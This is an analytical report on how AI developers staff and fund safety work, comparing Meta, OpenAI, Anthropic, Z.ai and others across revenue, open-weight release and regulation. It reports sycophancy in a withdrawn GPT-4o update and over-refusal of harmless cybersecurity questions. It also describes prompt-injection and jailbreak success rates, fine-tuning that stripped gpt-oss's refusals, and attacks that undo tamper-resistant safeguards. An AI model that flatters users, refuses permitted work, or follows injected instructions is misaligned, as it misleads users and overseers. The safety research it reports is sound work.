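In May 2026 Meta began laying off about a tenth of its roughly 78,000 employees. The cuts reached integrity teams, which remove harmful content (VCPost, 2026). Meta also moved 7,000 people to new AI projects, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*. Some of them may now do safety work, but Meta hasn't said so.

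### Safety teams at Meta Superintelligence Labs

While Meta was cutting reviewers, its new AI division produced the company's most detailed safety work so far. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 after spending nine months rebuilding its AI technology, according to Fortune (2026). The full safety report is dated 28 April, so outsiders waited almost three weeks for most of the evidence behind the launch.

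The report is more than 150 pages long and covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta decided that Muse Spark without safeguards was probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. It trained the model to refuse dangerous questions and added monitoring for persistent misuse, then judged the remaining risk acceptable. On one set of biological questions, Muse Spark with safeguards refused 98% of the time, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4.

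Some of these safeguards made the product less useful. Muse Spark on its own refused 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while the default Meta AI assistant refused 30.3%. A company that cared only about usage would have had reason to loosen the assistant's filter before launch.

The results were worse for agents. In one test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark and between 0.2% and 3% of the time against the three rival models. Meta pointed out that its product didn't yet let the model act through users' connected accounts, which most of these attacks would require.

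Two months later, Meta hired Virtue AI's founders and staff, who specialised in attacking AI agents and building protections for them. Meta parted ways with them about four months later, and a spokesperson said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, two of the three founders were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in Superintelligence Labs, and the third to the head of Meta's older research lab. Meta said it remained committed to safety, alignment and frontier risk. The May layoffs did not eliminate Meta's own safety teams, since the same two teams signed the July report on Muse Spark 1.1. In that report, Meta (2026) again reported a "high risk" finding before safeguards.

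### Meta's rise in the FLI index

Meta moved up from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index between the winter and summer editions. Its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even with its old score. xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9.

The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, more internal and external testing, and a bug bounty that covers catastrophic risks. Its reviewers also noticed a change in attitude after Meta reshuffled its leadership. Meta's assessment may also have benefited from the company answering the survey for the first time, and none of these steps required a large team.

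The reviewers still found serious faults. Meta didn't disclose some thresholds, and it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee can say about the company.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon are not part of the main comparison, but both train models and employ people to make AI safer. Microsoft said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. A year later, in its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, it reported more than 400, over half of them full-time.

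Those people write company rules, review sensitive uses, attack products to find weaknesses and build tools for customers. At the time, much of this work concerned products such as Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's models. Microsoft didn't begin public tests of MAI-1-preview, which it called its first foundation model trained end to end in-house, until August 2025. Microsoft's 400 therefore isn't comparable with Anthropic's 119 as a count of people making a developer's own frontier models safe.

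Amazon doesn't appear to have published a comparable number. It trains its own Nova models and sells access to Claude and other companies' models through its cloud service. Its safety filters work with many of these models.

Both companies have frameworks for severe risks from their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Amazon's rule that "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a danger threshold. Engineers who apply these safeguards may not be counted as safety staff.

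### Staff, funding and control of launches

A headcount can understate or overstate a large company's safety staffing. If an AI division has 100 safety staff, and 300 people in its parent's security, legal and abuse teams each spend a tenth of their time on its models, the full-time equivalent is 130. Counting only the division gives 100, and counting everyone gives 400. Alibaba and Google both present this difficulty because each has two layers of safety staff. A standalone lab's figure is easier to interpret because nearly all the relevant people work for the same company.

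Evidence is mixed on whether labs with wealthy parent companies fund safety more steadily than labs that depend on investors, though they should be able to. DeepMind has a long record of safety research inside Google, but Meta cut safety work while spending heavily on AI. OpenAI also dissolved safety teams while raising large sums, so a shortage of money explains little about the cuts at either Meta or OpenAI.

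The next table compares who controls launches.

| Developer | Known authority over a release |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No body with a clear power to overrule executives |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide risk levels; the framework gives the board no power over deployment |
| OpenAI | Leaders can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, but the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release |
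| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the framework; the trust can influence the company by electing directors |
| xAI | The framework names no decision-maker |

At Meta, the executive responsible for building competitive models also helps decide whether they are safe enough to release. Standalone labs have similar conflicts of interest, but OpenAI and Anthropic have at least some formal check by people outside management.

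### DeepMind and Meta compared

The Future of Life Institute graded DeepMind higher than Meta in all six domains, which suggests that having a large parent does not determine safety investment.

| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ |
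| Information sharing | B- | D+ |

A developer's history explains how much it devotes to safety better than whether it is a standalone lab or part of a big technology company. DeepMind's founders worried about advanced AI before Google bought the company, and its safety researchers had years to build their teams. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's main AI research lab and was long the company's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of human extinction. Meta's safety work became more visible after new leaders took over its AI division, although Mark Zuckerberg still controlled the company.

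More safety research doesn't guarantee a safer model. In Meta's tests, its Muse Spark model stayed honest under pressure 89.1% of the time, compared with 44.1% for DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Persistent attackers broke Gemini's safeguards 81.7% of the time and Muse Spark's 44.6% of the time. Meta chose these tests and had a reason to make its own model look good. The figures for both models exclude the extra protections in their companies' consumer apps.

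## Do customers and revenue models drive safety spending?

Customers affect which protections a developer builds more than they affect how much it devotes to safety overall. OpenAI, which has earned most of its money from individual ChatGPT subscribers, added age checks and mental-health safeguards after families sued it. Anthropic and Z.ai both sell mainly to businesses, yet Anthropic publishes more safety research than any other developer, while the Future of Life Institute counts none from Z.ai.

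### How customers can influence safety work

Business customers can write their demands into contracts. A bank that builds Claude into its software will want evidence that Anthropic protects the bank's data, keeps the service running and tests whether the model obeys instructions hidden in an email. Meeting these demands takes security engineers, testers and people who write documentation.

Individual users rarely negotiate terms with developers, but they far outnumber business customers, and some are children. Pressure from them usually comes after someone is hurt, through lawsuits, bad publicity and new legal duties.

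A developer that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has a financial reason to avoid protections that end a conversation. Companion apps have a similar incentive. Flat subscriptions weaken this incentive, because a customer who chats all day pays the same fee but costs more to serve. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month Anthropic said Claude would stay ad-free.

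Government customers can encourage or discourage safety spending. They may demand strict security for their data and also want a model with fewer restrictions on its use.

### Where the money comes from

| Developer | Period | Main sources of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 83% from customers who pay by use, 17% from subscriptions |
| OpenAI | Late 2024 | Mostly ChatGPT subscriptions |
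| OpenAI | March 2026 | More than 40% from businesses, according to the company |
| xAI | 2026 | Advertising on X, subscriptions and sales to businesses, in unknown proportions |
| Z.ai | 2025 | 73.7% from running models on customers' own infrastructure |
| MiniMax | 2025 | About 70% from consumer products, 30% from businesses |

The Anthropic percentages are based on Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which reports about $3.8 billion in usage fees and $789 million in subscriptions. Usage fees aren't quite the same as business sales, since a hobbyist can pay by use and a company can buy subscriptions. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share at roughly 80%.

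OpenAI told Bloomberg in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025). Its business sales have grown since, so its revenue mix now differs less from Anthropic's. OpenAI still reaches far more consumers. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

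The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from Wu and colleagues, who also found that Z.ai's job advertisements name government institutions and state-owned enterprises as target clients. When a client runs the model on its own machines, Z.ai may not see what users type, so it can't easily detect abuse or suspend an account. The client then takes on part of the safeguards work, which a count of Z.ai's staff would not include.

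### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They claimed ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI says it has hired a psychiatrist |
| 26 August 2025 | Raine's parents sue |
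| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it is building age prediction |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports working with more than 170 clinicians on ChatGPT's answers |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of contributing to deaths or psychological harm |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction |

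OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the hours when the person is active. It applies stricter rules to likely minors, and adults misclassified as minors can prove their age. Besides building the model, OpenAI has to keep paying to maintain it and handle appeals.

The Raine case probably sped up this work, given the timing, but it can't have started all of it because OpenAI had hired the psychiatrist earlier. Politicians and regulators were also pressing the company about children.

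The scale of the problem gave OpenAI another reason to act. The company estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said that, by its own measurement, its changes had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

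OpenAI hasn't published the cost of any of this. The 170 clinicians were mostly outside advisers. If each gave ten hours a month, they would equal about eleven full-time employees, and none of them would appear in a count of OpenAI's staff. The company's $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health is less than 0.02% of the $12 billion in revenue it expected for 2025.

### The dispute over adult content

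In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI needed age prediction for this plan as well as for protecting teenagers, so some of what it spent on age prediction was an investment in a new product.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode". The company fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Later articles rely on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story.

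OpenAI says Beiermeister discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She told the Journal that the accusation was "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo. TechSpot reported, and OpenAI maintains, that her dismissal was unrelated to any concerns she had raised.

The order of events fits both accounts. Without the evidence behind the complaint, outsiders can't tell whether her opposition played any part in her dismissal. The dismissal also doesn't show that OpenAI cut its safety staff, since it may have replaced her.

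OpenAI postponed adult mode, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Commercial pressure can therefore also discourage companies from releasing risky features. Adult mode might have attracted subscribers, but it could have brought more lawsuits and put off business customers.

### What businesses ask of Anthropic

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. The company's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Customers that large can insist on special terms.

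Large software buyers commonly ask for independent security audits, limits on how long a supplier keeps their data, and a promise not to train on it. In January 2025, Anthropic obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate helps satisfy purchasing departments, but an audit of a company's procedures doesn't establish that its next model will be safe.

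The specialists ITPro interviewed worried mostly about depending on one supplier. Charles Radclyffe, who runs a software company, advised buyers to ask how a supplier delivers its service and how much notice it gives before changing a model. The automation company Zapier surveyed 500 US executives, and 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day.

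In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. Withdrawing a model because it turned out to be dangerous would disrupt customers in the same way, so their demand for continuity can conflict with safety.

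Privacy can also conflict with safety. Investigators can detect more misuse if a developer keeps conversations for a while, but many businesses want the developer to delete them immediately. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Fable among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. If those issues arose from safety monitoring, the monitoring took staff time and also reduced Anthropic's sales.

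### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to put technology it had bought to any lawful use, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

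On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026).

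Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law concerned what the company did, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges cited the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, so a safety measure became a legal reason for the government to exclude the product.

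The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but it doesn't ban Claude elsewhere in the government. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The lost contract was worth at most about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The larger danger was that other customers would leave. In March, Anthropic's finance chief told the California court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company was asking for an emergency order at the time, so it had a reason to stress the harm. Its revenue kept growing despite the dispute, though it might have grown more without it. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario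 Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

Refusing the Pentagon needed lawyers and a willingness to lose business, but hardly any safety researchers.

### Safety work that customers don't buy

Customers pay for some safety work because they benefit from it directly, and developers pay for other work to avoid lawsuits. Research on future loss of control has much weaker commercial support.

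| Safety work | Commercial reason to pay for it |
|---|---|
| Data security and defences against hidden instructions | Business customers ask for it |
| Age checks and better answers in a crisis | Lawsuits and reputation |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Avoiding a disaster, though wrongly refused questions annoy customers |
| Interpretability | Possible future improvements to products |
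| Research on future loss of control | More reliable agents, but little direct demand |

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $1 billion. If they considered only their own money, they would not spend $2 billion to remove the risk, even though society would gain from it.

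According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The boundary between the two kinds of work is moving as developers use their own models more. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic therefore needs research on control for its own operations, though a developer that mainly wanted dependable coding agents could stop such research once the agents were dependable enough to sell.

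### Total spending or the mix

Selling to businesses does not seem to lead to more safety work overall, since Anthropic and Z.ai both do it but their safety work differs greatly. Z.ai is a much smaller company, which explains some of the difference in staff, but not why it describes only product safety. Consumer companies differ just as much. OpenAI has a large safety programme, while MiniMax has described very little safety work, even though 73% of its 2025 revenue came from outside China, where it faces foreign courts and regulators. xAI loosened its rules on sexual images while trying to make Grok more popular, and restricted such images only after a scandal.

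Changes over time don't support a strong link with revenue either. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, from $386 million to $4.59 billion, while its safety publications rose from 11 to 20. OpenAI expected its revenue to more than triple that year, but its safety publications fell from 12 to 9. Papers can take a year or more to write, so this is only a rough test.

Revenue explains the mix of safety work better, at least for safeguards. OpenAI's work on teenagers and mental health fits its huge consumer audience, and Anthropic's certifications fit its business customers. The match is imperfect because Anthropic also uses its consumer app to find business customers. According to The New Republic, Anthropic told investors that people who like Claude push for it at work. A scandal involving individual users could therefore also reduce its sales to businesses.

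### Does a safety reputation win customers?

Safety work could also attract business customers. A cautious bank, for example, may prefer a supplier known for careful testing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". This does not imply that care caused the success.

The Pentagon dispute is some evidence that a reputation for restraint can attract individual users. The day after Trump's order, Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. But the dispute also gave Anthropic enormous publicity, which may explain the downloads, and downloads of a free app are weak evidence of what would lead a customer to sign a million-dollar contract.

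Product quality is better supported than safety reputation as the reason businesses buy from Anthropic. Daily Sabah attributed the company's steady stream of business customers to its early focus on programming. Mowshowitz thought customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra helped slow Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth to 45% in the third quarter. Anthropic's reputation for safety hadn't obviously changed in those three months. That reputation may help the company get onto buyers' shortlists, but how much they spend seems to depend on how well the models work.

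## Does releasing open weights change safety spending?

Releasing a model's weights cuts the developer's cost of policing how the model is used, because the developer no longer runs every copy. It should also raise the cost of testing before release, because the weights can't be recalled afterward. Yet most developers that release the weights of their strongest models describe little such testing. Lower policing costs can't explain this, so open release is probably not the main reason these developers devote so little to safety.

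### From training to retirement

People use a closed model such as Claude through servers that its developer or a partner controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples.

| Stage | Closed service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Later safeguards can cover some gaps | Filtering matters more, because it may survive fine-tuning |
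| Testing before release | What can the model do without its refusals? | Also, what could outsiders train it to do? |
| Protecting the weights | For as long as the model is dangerous or valuable | Only until release |
| Watching for misuse | The developer pays for filters and investigators | Whoever runs the copy pays, or nobody does |
| Fixing a fault | The developer updates its service | The developer publishes a new version, and users may ignore it |
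| Stopping an abuser | The developer bans the account | There may be no account to ban |

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it could also return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. But such a rollback works only on Z.ai's own service, so people who have downloaded a faulty model can keep using it.

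The savings are smaller than the table suggests, because most open-weight developers also run a service of their own. Suppose a lab of 500 people has 40 safety staff. Fifteen train and test models, and 25 run filters and investigate abuse. The lab releases its weights, and three-quarters of its users move to copies hosted elsewhere. It might still need 10 of the 25, because someone has to be on call at night however few users remain. If it adds 4 people to test what outsiders could train the model to do, it has 29 safety staff. The safety share of its staff falls from 8% to 5.8%, assuming the 15 people no longer needed move to different work in the lab.

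Other companies take on some of the safety work that the developer no longer does. Google, Amazon and the Dutch firm Nebius offer Meta's largest open model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, and each could add its own filters. The model also runs on two Apple desktop computers, where only the user could monitor it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

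OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, in August 2025. Developers usually report how often a new open model refuses dangerous requests, but that describes only the version they publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

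The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on relevant questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text.

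OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Field | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the others; generally ahead of the Chinese models |
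| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Below o3 on every test; no model completed a simulated network attack without hints |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, but didn't advance the frontier. They lacked the capacity to retrain the Chinese models as they had retrained gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models, which makes gpt-oss look more capable by comparison. They also used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

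Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss was that similar models were already public. But Wallace and colleagues recognized that if each developer checks only how much more dangerous its model is than the last one, small increases could add up to a very dangerous open model without anyone refusing a release.

OpenAI hasn't said what the study cost. The paper lists five authors and, in its acknowledgments, more than thirty other people. If OpenAI used as much compute as its imagined attacker, it spent at least $1 million. Z.ai spent roughly $220 million on research and development in the first half of 2025, so a $1 million study would have taken less than 0.5% of that. Z.ai could probably afford such a study, though it might struggle to find the biologists it would need.

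OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it did no such retraining for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private. It tested a version without refusals instead, and considered this appropriate because outsiders can't retrain a model they can't download. That reasoning holds only while the weights stay secret, so a closed developer saves on fine-tuning tests but has to spend more on security. One other company, apparently Z.ai, reported some fine-tuning tests, but they covered deception or autonomy rather than biology or hacking.

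### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Refusal training is easy to undo, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, including some based on R1. Researchers have therefore looked for tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive fine-tuning.

Most early attempts modified a finished model. Circuit breaking, for example, retrains the model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful subjects while leaving the rest intact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo such methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. In earlier tests, another method, TAR, made models less fluent and still resisted attacks poorly.

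O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning dangerous knowledge by filtering its training data. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. Their stricter filter deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and attacked the models by trying to teach them the filtered-out knowledge.

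The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards withstood, and did as well as before on unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost less than $10,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A frontier developer would have far more text to filter, but would also spend far more on training.

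A model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried could stop an attacker who combined such information with fine-tuning. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Filtering probably suits cybersecurity less well than biology, because much of what a hacker needs to know also makes a model good at programming.

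The gpt-oss results suggest that mild data filtering achieves little. OpenAI removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable closed model trained without that halving. This may be because a model can learn a subject from half the documents on it.

The Future of Life Institute lists no tamper-resistant safeguards on the open models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, or on Meta's Llama 4. Some of these developers may have done more than this suggests, since they could filter their training data without telling anyone, but none has an obvious reason to hide it.

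### Six release policies

| Developer | Strongest models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open | Open |
| Z.ai | Open, though it held back GLM-5.3 for testing | Open |
| Mistral | Open, including Large 3 and Large 4 | Some open |
| Moonshot | Open, including Kimi K3 | Open |
| Alibaba | Closed, such as Qwen 3.5 Max | Many open |
| Meta | Closed, such as Muse Wonder | Some open since August 2026 |

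OpenAI and Google follow much the same policy as Alibaba and Meta. They release gpt-oss and Gemma, which are weaker than their flagship models.

A developer that releases open weights can still invest in training its models to refuse. On AIR-Bench, a Stanford test of whether models refuse requests they should refuse, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 0.86. Mistral's Large 3 scored 0.40. Refusal training protects people who use GLM on Z.ai's service, and perhaps careless users elsewhere, but it doesn't stop someone willing to fine-tune the refusals away.

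Outside testing differs more. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its latest model. Meta named eight organisations that had worked on Muse Spark, a closed-weight model.

Licences give some developers a little influence over their models after release. Under Meta's terms, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licences have no such requirement. Meta could use these agreements to require large hosts to monitor for misuse, but Financial Express says they are meant to stop rivals from profiting from Meta's research.

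### Meta's two changes of policy

Meta changed its release policy twice in 2026 under the same parent company and controlling shareholder. It had released its Llama models openly but kept Muse Spark closed in April. On 10 August it released the small Muse Glimmer openly and promised to open a larger model. It did so on 15 October, announcing the release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

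Meta's record doesn't clearly show that closing the weights led to more safety work. Muse Spark's safety report was far more detailed than anything Meta had published for Llama 4, but Muse Spark was also a more capable model, built by a new division with new leaders. Meta had also done serious tests while its models were open. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes trials of whether the model helped volunteers with cyberattacks or with planning chemical and biological attacks. The number of safety papers Meta published doesn't follow the policy either, since it fell in 2025, while Meta's models were still open.

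Meta still tested for safety when it returned to open weights. It evaluated Muse Glimmer under the part of its safety framework that covers open models, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). A copy of the model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk no higher than moderate. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a home computer, and it posed fewer dangers to test for than a flagship model.

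According to the news site Arab48, Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and is based on Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services. Meta had rated two earlier versions of Muse Spark as "high risk" before safeguards. If version 1.2 was as dangerous, the extra training would be a weak substitute for the monitoring that Meta relied on in April, because fine-tuning can remove that training. Meta also supplied software for fine-tuning the model, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Businesses need such tools to adapt the model, but the tools also make it easier for attackers to remove the safety training.

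Meta seems to decide model by model whether to release open weights. In September it wouldn't say whether it would do so for Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). TechCentral.ie reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI division, has said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

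Meta has published no safety headcount for any of these periods, so nobody outside can tell whether spending fell when it reopened its weights.

### The case for open release

A developer's own spending does not include the research that other people do on its open models. Anyone can examine an open model's internals, retrain it and publish the results without asking its developer. Much interpretability research and nearly all research on fine-tuning attacks needs this access. By contrast, OpenAI gave some outside testers a version of GPT-5.5 without refusals, but not its weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study the effect of filtering. OpenAI also benefited from open release in its gpt-oss study, because the Chinese models it used for comparison were free to download.

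In an essay released alongside Muse Glimmer, Mark Zuckerberg argues more broadly that the public is safer with wide access to advanced AI than with a few large companies controlling it (Shah, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models*). Concentrated power is a real danger, and safety headcounts don't measure it. But Zuckerberg is also promoting his company's products, and his argument fits poorly with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed.

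When safety work is divided among many organizations, none of them has to do any particular part of it. A university team can find a flaw in a DeepSeek model but can't repair the copies already in use. One host may block requests about nerve agents, but someone who wants to misuse the model can switch hosts or run it themselves. Outside research therefore replaces some of a developer's research and testing, but not the monitoring that a closed service provides.

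### Cause or common cause

In summer 2026, the three companies that the Future of Life Institute lists as releasing the weights of their strongest models (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 0.56 on the index, while the six that kept theirs closed averaged 1.63. This seems to support the idea that open release lowers safety investment, but the gap is smaller without the three leading labs. The remaining closed companies, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, averaged 0.95. The comparison is also slightly circular, because companies lose points on one of the 37 indicators for releasing weights without tamper-resistant protection.

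The idea that developers who release open weights spend less on safety fits individual companies poorly. xAI keeps its strongest models closed but had only about four safety staff. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released open models and produced two of the largest bodies of safety research.

Small budgets and a late start explain more of the pattern than open weights do. A little-known lab can win attention by giving its model away, and users run it on their own chips, but such a lab has few people to spare for safety. Meta is an exception because it is rich and, according to The Indian Express, turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Its present policy of selling its best model and giving away one that is harder to sell looks more like a commercial choice.

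The kind of work that is missing also suggests that open release isn't the main cause. Giving up control of a model can explain why a developer has few abuse investigators, but not why it hasn't published fine-tuning tests or filtered its training data. Both matter more once the weights are public, and data filtering is cheap. Keeping the weights closed doesn't reliably lead to more testing. Alibaba keeps Qwen 3.5 Max closed, and the institute found no published biological or cyber tests for that model either.

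## How much safety staffing is a response to regulation?

Regulation probably accounts for most of the content-security staff at Chinese developers, and for a growing number of testers, security engineers and compliance officers at Western ones. It accounts for a much smaller share of alignment and interpretability researchers, because the leading labs built those teams before any law required them. No developer is known to have said how many people it hired because of a law, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from what each law requires and when the teams appeared.

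### Which developers the rules cover

| Rules | Developers covered | Start | Work they create |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any company that offers a sufficiently advanced model in the EU | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | Risk tests, security, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports |
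| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds, for models available in New York | January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Annual audits from 2028 | Records and staff time for outside auditors |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits |
| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public | August 2023, with later additions | Content tests, filters, labels |

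The EU and the American states both identify advanced models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The threshold in the state laws is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. New York exempts universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It also exempts companies that only use or host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

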